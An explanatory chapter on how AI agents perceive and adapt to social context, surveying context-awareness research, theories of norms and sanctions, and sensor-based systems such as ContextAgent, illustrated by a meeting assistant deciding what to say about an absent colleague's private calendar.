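# AI agents that read their social surroundings and adapt to them

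## What social context is and how an agent uses it

Social context consists of the people present in a situation, their roles and relations, what they are doing, and what they expect of one another. People adjust to it all day, mostly without noticing. They lower their voices in a library, and they tell a friend jokes they would not tell a judge. Software has mostly ignored it. *Out of context* (Lieberman and Selker, 2000) observed that most programs at the time behaved the same way for beginners and experts, and for people working alone or with friends. This did little harm when programs ran on desktop computers and responded to one person's commands. It matters more for AI agents that join meetings, answer messages on a user's behalf and handle information about other people.

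A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what text comes next, which lets it answer questions and write. A vision-language model also takes images as input. An agent is an AI system, here usually built around a language model, that takes actions as well as answering questions. It may send an email, open a file or speak in a call. *From Deliberately Constructed Systemic Representations of the World of Activity to Dialogue* (2026) describes the cycle that produces these actions. The model's output requests a tool, such as a calendar search, and the result returns to the model as new input, which shapes the next action.

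### An assistant in a meeting

Suppose a team of eight meets every week by video call. An assistant agent attends to take notes and answer factual questions. One team member, Ana, also uses the agent to arrange her appointments, so it has access to her private calendar. Today Ana is absent, and her calendar shows her at a hospital from ten until noon. A colleague, Ben, asks why she is away, and nobody answers.

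The agent could read out the entry, say that Ana is out until noon, say that it cannot discuss her calendar, message Ana to ask what she would like people to hear, or stay silent. Nobody has given it a rule for this case. Most people would see at once that reading out the entry is a bad idea and that "she's out until noon" will probably do, but it is harder to say what they took into account.

A cue is an observable sign of the social context, such as a person's tone of voice, the job title under a name, a closed door or a queue. A norm is a group's shared standard for which behaviour is acceptable, backed up by people's reactions. A sanction is any reaction that signals disapproval of a behaviour, from silence to exclusion. Behaviour is appropriate when it fits what the people in the situation expect. Appropriate behaviour is not always morally right, since a group can expect everyone to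 laugh at a cruel joke.

### From location to social situation

Computer scientists began studying context when computers became portable. In 1994 Schilit, Adams and Want, in *Context-Aware Computing Applications*, named three aspects of it: where you are, who you are with, and what resources are nearby. They worked at Xerox with a palm-sized device whose infrared signal showed which room its owner was in. Their idea of context also included lighting, noise, the cost of communication, and the social situation, such as whether you are with your manager or a co-worker. In the meeting, the three aspects are a video call, seven colleagues, and a calendar the agent can access.

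In *Towards a Better Understanding of Context and Context-Awareness* (1999), Dey and Abowd objected that defining context with a list doesn't help classify an item that is not on the list. They instead defined context as any information that helps to describe the situation of an "entity", their word for a person, place or object that matters to what a user and an application do together. The user and the application are entities too. They applied the definition to a user adding up a list of weights in a spreadsheet. The user's location is context because a user in the United States needs the sum in pounds and a user in Canada needs it in kilograms. The presence of other people in the room is not context because it doesn't affect the task.

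The second verdict depends heavily on whose or what weights they are. If they are patients' body weights and the screen faces a waiting room, the other people matter more than the units do.

Dey and Abowd also identified four primary types of context: location, identity, time and activity. A system can use these to find further information. From a person's identity, for example, it can look up an email address, a list of friends or that person's relationships to others nearby. In the meeting, the agent looks up the name attached to Ben's voice in the staff directory and finds that he is Ana's peer, not her manager.

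Dey and Abowd define a context-aware system as one that uses context to provide relevant information or services, where relevance depends on the user's task. In the meeting, Ben's task is to find out why Ana is away, and the most relevant information the agent has is the hospital appointment, so a system that considered only his task would read it out. The answer affects Ana most, but she is neither the person asking nor in the room. Dey and Abowd drew their examples from tour guides and spreadsheets, where the answer seldom affects anyone but the person asking. An earlier definition from Georgia Tech, in *Context-awareness in wearable and ubiquitous computing*, included the user's social and even emotional state, but it too was about the user, and according to the same page, most work until then had dealt only with location.

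### Five factors of appropriateness

Later work starts from the behaviour and examines what makes people find it appropriate. *Social appropriateness in HMI*, an article on human-machine interaction, proposes the Five Factor Model of Social Appropriateness (FASA), which combines findings from several disciplines. The factors are the type of action, the situation, the individuals, the relations between them, and the standards of customary practice.

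The type of action covers what the agent might do or not do, since the model counts omissions as actions. The agent therefore needs to consider staying silent after a direct question as carefully as it would a reply. The type of action also includes its purpose and consequences. For example, telling the team when Ana will return lets them plan, but she can't take back the reason for her absence once the agent has shared it.

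The situation includes the place, the time, the degree of formality and seriousness, and the roles people typically play in such a setting. It is more than a list of these details, because participants have to work out which situation they are in before they can interpret the rest. A room full of weeping people in black may be a funeral or a scene in a play. Ben's question is ambiguous in a similar but milder way. The same words in a transcript could mean that he wants to know who will present Ana's slides, or that he is making conversation while the others find their documents.

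Differences between individuals can be enough to decide what the agent should do. Ana may have told the whole team about the appointment yesterday, or she may have kept it even from her family.

Relations concern closeness and power. If Ana's manager had asked, the manager might reasonably expect to be told that the absence is approved, but not necessarily the reason for it. The agent also has a relation to Ana. It has her calendar because she uses the agent to arrange her appointments, and Ben has no part in that arrangement.

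Standards of customary practice range from the habits of one group to norms that claim to bind everybody, such as respect for a person's dignity. One team posts the reasons for absences in a shared channel, and in the office next door nobody would dream of asking. (Why such standards have any hold on people is a matter for the next section.)

The factors affect each other. Suppose the customer ahead of you in a queue picks up her groceries and walks out without paying. By the standards of shops, this is theft. But the cashier does not look up, and only because nobody protests, you conclude that the woman owns the shop or has an account there. This guess about her and her relation to the shop overrides the suspicion that the custom of paying created.

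FASA does not weight its factors or claim that its list is complete. It is best used as a checklist. A designer can go through it to find what she has left out, such as the absent Ana, but she cannot use it to determine which sentence the agent should produce.

### The loop

An agent that adapts to its setting has to do five things, and usually more than once.

1. It gathers cues. In the meeting these are the transcript, the list of participants with their job titles, and whatever the agent has stored from earlier meetings.
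2. It interprets them. A cue means little until something connects it to the situation. Loud voices may go with a quarrel or with a birthday, and "Why is Ana away?" may be a question about cover or about Ana.
3. It settles whether it needs more. The agent could search further, put a question to someone, or wait a few seconds in case a colleague replies to Ben first. Each of these has a price, and opening the calendar may itself be a step too far.
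4. It acts, which includes staying silent.
5. It revises after people react. Ben may say "ah, fine" and move on. The manager may change the subject abruptly, or Ana may write that evening to ask the agent never to mention her appointments again.

People go through similar steps, and they too can fail at any of them. Someone who runs into an acquaintance in the street may not notice that he keeps checking the time, or may notice but think he is just fidgety. If the acquaintance then ends the conversation abruptly and the person puts it down to a bad day, the last step has failed too, and their next chance meeting will go no better.

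Early context-aware systems detected events and acted on them, but their designers had decided in advance what those events meant. Schilit and his colleagues wrote simple if-then rules, one of which monitored an electronic badge attached to the office coffee maker and played the sound of a rooster whenever anybody made coffee. A person had judged that colleagues would want to hear about fresh coffee, and the rule did not allow for days when they didn't. Dey and Abowd were explicit about this division of labour. Their tour guide displays information about a site when a visitor walks up to it, because the designer has concluded that approaching a site means being interested in it.

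An agent built on a language model interprets much of the social context while it is in use. Its designers don't have to write a rule for when someone asks about an absent colleague, because the model can draw on a great deal of text about offices, illness and tact. Later sections cover the evidence on how reliably it does so.

The loop also has two weak points that come from how these models work. The first is that social context affects the agent's conduct only as far as it gets into what developers call the model's "context", the text and other input it can process at one time. If the agent receives a transcript and no video, it cannot take into account the look that two colleagues exchange after Ben's question. The second is the revising step, which depends on a record of earlier exchanges. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) points out that a language model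 is stateless. It retains nothing between calls, and earlier exchanges reach it only when the surrounding software carries their text forward. Software can shorten or drop that text. If Ana's evening message is missing from next week's input, the agent goes into the meeting as if she had never sent it.

### Adaptation, personalisation and instructions

Adaptation to a social setting is easily confused with personalisation and instruction following. Personalisation fits an agent to one user's tastes, while instruction following means doing what someone with the authority to ask has asked for. A simple way to tell adaptation from personalisation is to change either the user or the people present and keep the other the same. If Ana is the user throughout, and the agent gives the reason for an absence when only her husband is on the line but withholds it from the team, it is adapting to the setting.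 If the same people are present but the user changes, and the agent writes short messages for Ana and long ones for Ben, it is personalising.

In practice they overlap. Ana's wish for privacy is a personal preference, but under FASA it is also one of the facts about individuals that appropriateness depends on. Instructions overlap with the setting too, because people phrase them with ordinary cases in mind. Ana may once have told the agent to answer any questions about her schedule, thinking of people who want to book a meeting. An agent that applies her words literally will read the hospital entry to seven people. If Ben says, "You've got her calendar, just look," that is also an instruction, though it is doubtful that he is entitled to give it. An agent can know its user's tastes well and follow instructions, and still embarrass her in front of other people.

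### Dourish's objection

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context* (2004), the computer scientist Paul Dourish argued that it is a mistake to treat social context as something there to be found, as this discussion has so far, and that better sensors would not correct the mistake. He traced it to a clash between two traditions. Engineers look for descriptions of the world that hold no matter who is observing, while the sociologists they liked to cite held that social facts exist only as far as people recognise them and act on them. On the sociologists' view, the people involved create context, which makes it "something that people do".

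Dourish found four assumptions under the usual definitions and answered each of them. The last column applies his answers to the meeting.

| Usual assumption | Dourish's answer | In the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Context is information, which software can encode. | It is a relation: a thing is or is not context for a particular activity. | Ana's job title bears on who covers for her and hardly at all on why she is away. |
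| Designers can mark out in advance what counts. | The scope shifts as people act. | A client joins the call halfway through, and an aside among colleagues becomes a statement to an outsider. |
| What is relevant stays the same each time an activity takes place. | It belongs to the particular occasion. | Last week the team joked about absences; this week one of them has had a death in the family. |
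| Context is separate from the activity that goes on within it. | The activity produces it and keeps it going. | Ana's absence was background until Ben asked about it. |

His own example is two people talking about a book they have read. The book's author is the topic. The scorer of the winning goal in the 1953 FA Cup final is irrelevant, unless the book is about sporting trivia. What we would normally call context falls between these, such as the history the two people share or the author's upcoming visit to a local bookshop. But the conversation can turn context into topic. If one of them remarks that this is a rather public place for such a talk, they are now talking about their location, which a designer would have classed as context.

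Dourish argues that people show each other, as they interact, which norm they take to be in force, rather than simply carrying out norms already in the background, and that a rule is shared because people choose to follow it. "Hello" can be a greeting, a rebuff or a joke, depending on who says it and when.

Designers have a reply, much of it published before Dourish wrote. Dey and Abowd had conceded that nobody can list the important aspects of all situations, because these change from one situation to the next, so they preferred a test to a list. They also had practical reasons for letting the designer decide what is relevant. Users would find it tedious to state everything that bears on what they are doing, and most would not know what to state, whereas the designer has had time to think about it. Dourish accepted that software works by representation and that context matters a great deal.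 He gave no step-by-step guidelines, and his example projects dealt with network security, adaptable software and the arrangement of documents on a screen, none of which involved answering someone like Ben.

Language models strengthen the designers' case but don't settle the argument. Work on agents still treats context as material to arrange. *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* (2026) defines a context as a sequence of items, each a piece of content with a certain level of authority. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) supplies a notation for how that material is laid out and how it changes from turn to turn. This is a new form of the representational view, which engineers probably need. But the material can now be open-ended text, so the designer no longer has to specify beforehand which parts of it will matter. This partly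 answers Dourish on the second and third rows of the table. His deeper claim, that the meaning of a situation may never be separable from the people who make it, is philosophical, and an agent could consistently behave well in meetings without refuting it.

The objection remains nearly as strong against a system that fixes its list of cues in advance. For example, an agent might check four things before it speaks: the room, the time, the names of those present and their job titles. It has a rule to withhold personal details when a manager is on the call. In our meeting, the manager already knows about the hospital because she approved the leave, but the client who has just joined should not hear about it. The agent cannot represent "client" or what the manager already knows. If the manager leaves the call, it might mention the hospital in front of the client. More sensors would not help,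 because the mistake was deciding in advance what a manager's presence means.

A fixed list also leaves out the agent, whose own actions change the context. Suppose it answers Ben with "I'm not able to share the reason for Ana's absence." It has disclosed nothing from the calendar, but everyone now suspects that there is something to disclose, and the next question will be different as a result. The agent therefore has to reassess the context after each thing it does, not just once at the start.

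Dourish's most usable suggestion is that systems should display their own context, so that people can judge what a system is doing and correct it. Schilit and colleagues made a similar point ten years earlier, when they warned that adaptation confuses people who do not know what an application takes into account. The meeting assistant could follow this suggestion with just a note beside its name, visible to everyone, that it has access to Ana's calendar, and a setting that lets Ana decide what it may say about her when she is not there.

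## What makes behaviour appropriate

An agent that does not tell Ana's team about her hospital appointment is trying to match what the team expects. There are two rival explanations of what such an expectation consists of and why people keep to it. The first is that people do what someone like them does in that kind of place, much as a language model continues a text. The second is that people avoid what others will punish, which leaves open why others bother to punish it. The difference matters for design because an agent would need to look for different evidence depending on which explanation is right.

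### Completing a pattern

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) model a person as an actor with something like a language model in the brain. The actor takes in an observation, recalls relevant memories, predicts what the person would do next, and does it. To act appropriately, the actor works out what kind of situation this is and what kind of person it is playing, and then predicts how that kind of person would behave there.

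In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana on a table. She is hungry and likes apples, so she probably eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she probably eats the banana. Remembering that eating apples is forbidden would have the same effect, probably more strongly, and she would also recall it in many other situations involving apples. If the banana were replaced by a plate, she would not need a memory to know not to eat the plate, because that knowledge is in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

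Sanctions enter as one more kind of memory. Write p(a | c) for the probability that an actor does a in context c. Let m be a memory of somebody doing a, or something that means nearly the same in that context, and meeting with disapproval. The actor is sensitive to the sanction if

p(a | c, m) < p(a | c)

The inequality means that adding the remembered sanction to the context lowers the probability of the sanctioned act. For example, Alice is sensitive to cold stares if she would take the apple nine times in ten, but only six times in ten when she recalls a colleague getting a cold stare for it. The inequality does not require Alice to dislike stares or assign a value to them, and the stare can be directed at someone else. Similarly, telling a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately changes what your friend expects of prime ministers, even though the prime minister will never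 hear of it and so isn't punished.

People also have to learn what counts as disapproval. Briggs, an anthropologist who lived with Inuit people in northern Canada, missed repeated warnings against showing emotion in public, and her hosts had to apply stronger and stronger sanctions before she understood. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) retell her story in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, an earlier and longer version of the theory.

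In this theory, a norm is behaviour that a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages among people who are mostly strangers. A pattern is conventional if people repeat it because of precedent. This definition is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "norm". It excludes the habits of Ana's team because they depend on the history of eight particular people, though those habits can still make an act appropriate or inappropriate within the team.

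Leibo and colleagues set out to explain five features of norms without assuming that people maximise a reward:

- Norms depend on context, because everything the actor notices about the situation, including its own role, shapes the prediction.
- They are largely arbitrary, because precedent can build up around almost any behaviour, whether or not it is fair or efficient.
- They usually work automatically. Lowering your voice indoors is a short and very probable continuation, whereas deliberation is a long chain of them.
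- They can change fast, because each person who switches adds a precedent for the next.
- They rest on sanctions, though here the theory gets its result by definition.

The theory also distinguishes explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, which they can't put into words precisely, such as how close to stand in conversation. An explicit norm affects behaviour only when it comes to mind, whereas an implicit one is learned into the weights through repetition. When the two conflict, people tend to follow the implicit norm, at least in private. In 2024 Leibo and colleagues gave the example of a road with a posted limit of 65 miles per hour where everyone expects you to drive at 75. A driver may obey the sign one day and keep up with the traffic the next, perhaps because another driver honked.

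Leibo and colleagues object to theories of reward because a modeller has to supply the rewards from outside, as numbers, and small changes in how these rank can change the result dramatically. They do not deny that incentives affect people, but they claim that pattern completion explains the same behaviour with one mechanism, while reward theories need both a drive to maximise and a list of what people value. But their explanation starts with a network trained on human culture, which already contains a great many norms, so their theory is less economical than this comparison suggests. They concede that they have less to say about how culture first arose. The theory is most convincing as an account of how adults who already share a culture carry it on.

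### Punishing the same things

One of the theories of reward they oppose is a model that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast published in 2012. An essay on AI and democracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes the model, which assumes that people pursue their own interests and have no special wish to help the group. A norm holds when they find it worthwhile to punish the same behaviours, and therefore to avoid those behaviours themselves. This is an equilibrium, a state in which nobody does better by changing only their own conduct.

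Most theories of norms try to explain why people comply. Hadfield and Weingast focus on why people punish, because if punishment is reliable, complying is in people's self-interest. They study third-party punishment, in which someone other than the victim punishes according to the group's standard. It ranges from mockery to expulsion. If a colleague lies to Ben and Ben stops helping him, Ben is retaliating, which requires only his own sense of right and wrong. If Ana, whom the lie did not affect, also stops helping the colleague because people at the firm treat lying as unacceptable, she is engaging in third-party punishment.

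Ana gives up a useful contact by doing this. The essay calls her motive an open question and offers three possible explanations. People may have an innate taste for punishing wrongdoers. People who fail to punish may be punished themselves. Or Ana may be signalling that she still supports the group's order and wants it to last. Only the first depends on human psychology, so the other two could in principle apply to software.

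Ana and her colleagues also have to punish the same things. Hadfield and Weingast use the term "classification institution" for whatever determines which acts a group treats as punishable. Courts and legislatures are examples. In small groups the institution can be entirely implicit, so that you can learn the classification only by watching what people do, avoid and criticise, or by asking them. Larger groups run into more ambiguous cases and need someone who can settle them. Medieval Iceland elected a "law speaker", who memorised and recited the law and had the final word on what it was. As Leibo and colleagues describe, no state enforced his decisions, so victims collected their own fines or sold the right to collect them to somebody stronger.

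The Knight First Amendment Institute essay concludes that an agent needs normative competence, not just a list of norms. Normative competence is the ability to notice sanctions, identify the behaviour that caused them, and adjust later conduct. The agent also has to predict how the group's institution would classify a new case and whether anyone would act on the classification.

### Silly rules

If people are self-interested, it is odd that they spend effort punishing acts that harm nobody. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield offered an explanation in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018). They call a rule important if one person's compliance directly benefits somebody else, as with speed limits, and silly if it does not, as with many dress codes. A rule that is silly in this sense may still matter to the people who follow it.

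The main illustration comes from ethnographers who studied the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They even smoke the feathers, use only dark ones, and keep the arrows warm. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine trips and used nine of them, since they shot most of their game with shotguns. An AI system that learned arrow-making by watching them might drop the steps that don't improve the arrows. But when one man made his arrows longer and with bright feathers, the others mocked him. He was also the only man who did not socialise with the rest of the village.

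The proposed explanation is that silly rules help group members learn who will punish violations. In the simulations, each group has 100 members, who meet in pairs, one as a potential victim and one as a bystander. An outsider breaks the rule unless the bystander has signalled that she will punish him. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the outsider complies and loses 1 if he doesn't, so membership is worthwhile only if more than half of the bystanders are punishers. Under a silly rule, the victim gains and loses nothing, but both members still see whether the other is a punisher. Encounters under silly rules are in addition to those under important rules.

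Members do not know the true share of punishers, so they estimate it from experience as α / (α + β), where α is the number of punishers counted so far and β is the number of non-punishers. A confident member starts as if she had counted 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers, and a shaken member as if he had counted 1.2 and 0.8. Both start with an estimate of 0.6, but meeting a single non-punisher lowers the confident member's estimate to 0.59 and the shaken member's to 0.40. If the shaken member leaves, he does not return. Silly rules let him see many more bystanders before he has much to lose.

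The simulations supported this when signalling placed little burden on members. With the true share at 0.6 and members' confidence shaken, about 75 per cent of groups in which silly rules governed nine encounters in ten survived 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members left. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilised. When the true share was 0.4, so that members could expect to lose by staying, groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner, which the authors count as a benefit. But when members were already confident, silly rules only added to their burden, and when signalling was very burdensome, the groups with the most silly rules collapsed rapidly.

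This argument assumes that people who punish any violations punish all of them. Otherwise, you can't infer from a bystander's reaction to a bare head how she would react to theft. In an office, the person who frowns at trainers may well overlook a padded expense claim, and people would then be wrong to take a strict dress code as a sign that more serious rules are enforced.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Hadfield and Leibo, tested a related idea in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), using software that learns by trial and error to collect reward. Eight players at a time gathered berries of 24 colours. One colour was poisonous, and 100 steps after a player ate it, that player's reward for each berry fell from 4 points to 1. In one condition there were no rules, and the players never learned to avoid the poison. In another, eating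 the poisonous berry gave a player a mark that the others could see, and anyone who hit a marked player with a "punishing beam" earned a net 15 points, while the target lost 35. In a third condition, eating a particular harmless berry also marked a player for punishment.

Players with the extra taboo spent less time poisoned throughout training. They also seldom went back to punishing the innocent, as some groups with only the useful rule did. Their total reward was higher only in the middle stages of training, because pointless punishment also reduces reward. The extra taboo probably helps because twice as many forbidden berries give players more chances to learn how to punish, which they must learn before anyone has a reason to comply. However, the experimenters supplied the rules and rewarded players for enforcing them, so the result does not explain why people make such rules or volunteer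 to punish.

Invented silly norms are also useful for testing language models, because the models cannot have learned them in training. *Reading the Room* (2026) uses 48 of them to study whether models learn from a community's reactions.

### A dress code nobody can justify

Suppose everyone at Ana's firm wears a jacket to present to clients, even on video. The written dress code is "smart casual", and nobody remembers how the custom started. Cleo, who joined last week, asks the assistant agent what to wear for her first presentation.

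An agent that follows Leibo and colleagues would check what people in Cleo's position have worn on such occasions and whether anyone remarked on an exception. It would give the written dress code little weight against years of practice. An agent that follows Hadfield and Weingast would consider who at the firm can decide what is acceptable and whether colleagues would react to a breach. In an ordinary week, both agents would tell Cleo to wear a jacket.

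Now suppose the managing partner announced last month that jackets are optional. Two people have since presented without one, and nobody reacted. An agent that goes by precedent still has hundreds of jackets to set against two shirts, and it may well recommend the jacket. An agent that tracks enforcement has learned that the authority has changed the rule and that colleagues have stopped punishing, so it tells Cleo to suit herself. The accounts also suggest different things about the people:

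| At the firm | If people complete patterns | If people avoid punishment |
|---|---|---|
| A long-serving employee presents with the camera off. | He probably wears the jacket out of habit. | He leaves it off, because nobody can react. |
| A heatwave makes jackets miserable. | Most keep them on until they see others take theirs off. | People go without once the discomfort outweighs a frown. |
| The firm abolishes the dress code. | Its other norms carry on as before. | Staff see less enforcement and may grow unsure whether important rules still hold. |

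The first two rows would not easily settle which account is right, because each account can explain a result that seems to contradict it. If the employee takes his jacket off, a defender of pattern completion can say that a call without a camera is a different situation with its own precedents. If he keeps it on, a defender of the equilibrium account can say that he would punish himself by feeling foolish without it. The third row is a better test, because only the equilibrium account, with its silly rules, gives a reason to expect damage elsewhere. The berry experiment supports that prediction, but its players were built to maximise reward, so it cannot show that people do.

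Evidence from people doesn't settle the question either. Leibo and colleagues cite a study of Hadza bow makers, who make effective hunting bows without knowing some of the design trade-offs and mostly justify their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". This counts against the idea that they calculate the best bow, but they may still follow custom to avoid the kind of mockery that the unusual Awá arrow-maker faced.

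Whichever account is right, an agent benefits from knowing that the jacket rule is silly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two mistakes it could otherwise make. It might assume that all rules are equally likely to differ elsewhere. The firm's Lisbon office may well have no jacket rule, but it will almost certainly forbid leaking client data. The agent might also treat all enforced rules as equally important. If Cleo has left her jacket at home and found an error in the client's figures, and has time to fix only one, the agent should tell her to correct the figures.

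They left open whether agents should help enforce silly rules. If many agents joined a group and ignored these rules, people would see less enforcement and might become less sure of one another. If agents did enforce them, a custom that people had treated lightly might become strict.

### When the norm is unjust

Suppose the women in Ana's team always take the minutes, and the manager asks the agent to pick a minute-taker each week. Everyone expects it to pick a woman, and a woman who declines gets a reputation for being difficult. Leibo and colleagues cite research by Babcock and others which found that women volunteer for such unrewarding tasks more often than men, are asked to do them more often, and agree more often.

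Under both accounts, the agent acts appropriately if it picks a woman, because there is a long line of precedent and people punish departures from it. Neither account implies that the choice is morally right. Leibo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there is "no neat mapping" from appropriate to morally good. Their example was slavery, which involved conduct that people at the time considered appropriate and that people now find abhorrent. They took no position on whether some moral truths are universal.

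They argued that calling something moral asserts that the community approves of it, which encourages people to do it. This view has trouble explaining reformers. An abolitionist in a slaveholding town called slavery wrong while knowing that her neighbours approved of it. A defender could reply that she spoke for a wider community, or was trying to create a new pattern of disapproval. The theory also allows for reform, and holds that demands for it often come from people's sense of who they are. But these replies explain what her words did without settling whether she was right.

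The equilibrium model is equally neutral about what a group punishes. A clear and stable rule can still be cruel if enough people keep enforcing it. Hadfield and Weingast argue that a classification institution needs features such as clarity, generality and neutrality, which legal philosophers associate with the rule of law. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue this because these features keep the order stable, not because the features are good in themselves.

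The essay adds two ideas that might help. One is democracy, in which the institution respects everyone's equal worth and the members can change it. This would give the women in the team grounds for complaint and a way to pursue it, but the essay brings the value of equal worth to the model from outside, and self-interested punishers could sustain an order just as well without it. The other is Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined fair-minded observer whom people consult about their own conduct. Smith's moral person wants to avoid deserving blame, even where nobody would blame her, so being right is different from merely going unpunished. But the essay also says that the spectator judges by the community's standards, and a spectator who had learned his standards in this team might see nothing wrong with the minutes.

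*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) offers a test based on what the people affected would agree to, rather than on what people punish. It would have AI systems interpret rules this way, using shortcuts where working out the agreement in full would take too much effort. An "emergency vehicles only" sign, for example, may lose its purpose once the emergency is over. For the minutes, the test favours a rota, since the women would be unlikely to accept the present arrangement if they had an equal say. But the agent would have to estimate what they would agree to, and asking them might mislead it, because a woman who knows she would be penalised for refusing may say that she doesn't mind.

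The agent can be competent about a norm without complying with it. It needs to know that the team expects a woman to take the minutes, if only to foresee how people will react to anything else. It can then tell the manager about the pattern and propose a rota, which some of the team will find inappropriate at first. The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute asks for more than competence. It wants agents to take part in third-party punishment, for instance by refusing to deal with businesses that flout the law. In this team, an agent that did so indiscriminately would join in disapproving of the woman who declined. The essay limits the duty to fair punishment, so the agent would first need a standard of fairness that it had not simply copied from the team. (Whether an agent should adapt to such a group at all is a question for a later section.)

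## How an agent gathers social cues

To tell Cleo whether she needs a jacket, an agent needs information about what her colleagues wear and how they react when somebody dresses differently. It can get this only from the sensors and software it can access. An agent in smart glasses may have a camera, a microphone, and sensors for location and motion. A software agent, like the assistant in Ana's meetings, relies on messages, calendars and staff directories. Many designs convert this material into text before a language model interprets it, and the conversion can remove details that a person in the room would notice.

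### What each source can reveal

| Source | What an agent can learn | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Where the user is, who else is there, how they stand, what signs say | Anything behind the user or between two pictures |
| Microphone | Who is speaking, their words, tone and pauses | People who stay silent |
| Location sensor | That the user is in a restaurant or a clinic | Whether she works there |
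| Motion sensor | Whether the user is walking or still | Why she stopped |
| Message thread | Who writes to whom, how formally, and how fast they answer | What the same people said over lunch |
| Recipient list | Who will get a reply, and whom somebody has just added | Who will forward it |
| Calendar | Who is busy, and who meets whom | Whether the meeting happened, and how it went |
| Organisation chart | Formal rank and reporting lines | Friendships, feuds and informal influence |

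The recipient list is a software agent's closest equivalent to seeing who is in the room. Suppose Ben writes to the team about Ana's absence and, three messages later, someone adds a client to the thread. The agent can read the client's exact address with almost no processing, whereas a camera would have to capture her arrival and a model would have to recognise her. But one address may stand for a mailing list with two hundred readers, so an agent that counts addresses would underestimate its audience. The organisation chart is also incomplete, since it shows Cleo's manager but not the colleague whom everyone asks about clothes.

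An agent learns more by combining sources. If a colleague who usually answers Ben within minutes leaves one message unanswered for two days, she may be showing disapproval, or she may be on holiday. The agent can't tell which from the thread alone, but it might be able to from her calendar.

Sensors in the surroundings can supplement the ones a user wears. *Proactive Computing* (2026) lists smart-home sensors, cameras, microphones, and Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices as possible sources. A Bluetooth signal, for example, could indicate that a colleague's phone is nearby without any picture of the colleague. *Proactive Conversational Assistant for a Procedural Manual Task* (2026) describes camera input as rich but largely redundant, and presents an assistant that runs on the device and guides a user through a manual task using only sound and motion data. These data may be enough to tell which step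 of a task someone has reached, but they are less promising for social context, because neither sensor would register a manager who walks in and says nothing.

### ContextAgent: from sensors to an offer of help

*ContextAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for smart glasses and earphones that offers help without being asked. In one example, the user reaches a bus stop just after the bus has left. The system handles such a situation in four steps.

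1. The wearable devices record video from the user's viewpoint and the sound around her. Her phone contributes notifications, such as calendar events and hotel reservations.
2. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, describes the video in one or two sentences. Its prompt asks for the place, the important objects, any readable signs, what the user is doing, and the arrangement and actions of other people. A speech recognition program, Whisper, transcribes what people say.
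3. The software joins these texts with a "persona", a short description of the user's identity, preferences and past behaviour.
4. A language model writes out its reasoning and then gives a score from 1, for no need of help, to 5. If the score is 3 or more, the agent picks from a set of 20 tools, such as a bus timetable or a ride-booking service, and composes a response. Otherwise it stays silent.

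In the second step, the vision-language model without guidance described a user as tying a shoe while sitting on the floor. When the prompt included five sample descriptions, the model also mentioned the gym and its equipment, which makes it much easier to guess what the user might need. The prompt also limits the description to what is directly observable, excluding the user's intentions and thoughts, so that a later model that also has the persona can interpret it.

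A transcript loses the tone of voice. The language model receives the same word whether Ben says "fine" warmly or through gritted teeth. It may also be unclear who spoke. *ProMemAgent* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system, from some of the same researchers, that labels speech as the user's or someone else's. These labels distinguish Ana's promise from one made to her, but not Ben from the client.

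To test ContextAgent, Yang and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,000 samples from nine areas of daily life, including work, travel and chitchat. Annotators wrote 200 of them and checked the rest, which language models generated. Each sample has labels for whether the user wants help and, if so, which tools the agent should use. The researchers compared ContextAgent with six alternatives: an earlier system called Proactive Agent, four ways of putting ten worked examples in a model's prompt, and fine-tuning (further training) on scene descriptions without personas.

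| Model and method | Right about whether to help | Missed a need | Offered unwanted help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Proactive Agent | 79.9% | 13.6% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on scenes only | 77.5% | 8.8% | 13.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, examples with personas and reasoning | 86.7% | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ContextAgent | 89.4% | 1.3% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4o, examples with personas and reasoning | 92.1% | 5.7% | 2.0% |
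| Qwen2.5-72B, examples with personas and reasoning | 93.5% | 3.7% | 2.7% |

ContextAgent made a small model nearly as accurate as much larger ones, which matters if the model has to run on a phone. But it offered unwanted help about twice as often as the same small model with examples in its prompt. The accuracy score treats the two kinds of error as equal. A user alone at a bus stop can ignore a needless timetable, whereas the same interruption during a colleague's bad news could do real harm. (How an agent should weigh the two is a matter for the next section.)

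The models in these tests date from 2022 to early 2025 and are several generations old, so current models would probably score higher. The comparison between kinds of input will probably hold for longer than the scores. Without personas, ContextAgent's accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 89.4 to 77.5 per cent. In a separate test on real recordings, replacing the guided scene descriptions with unguided ones lowered scores by two to five percentage points, depending on the model. Information about the user therefore helped more than a better description of the scene.

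Much of what the benchmark measures is personalisation, so the result is limited evidence of social skill. The personas describe only the user, and the correct answer is what the user would want. When a friend proposes an outing, for example, ContextAgent checks the weather and the user's diary, but the score doesn't account for whether the friend minds that the glasses are listening.

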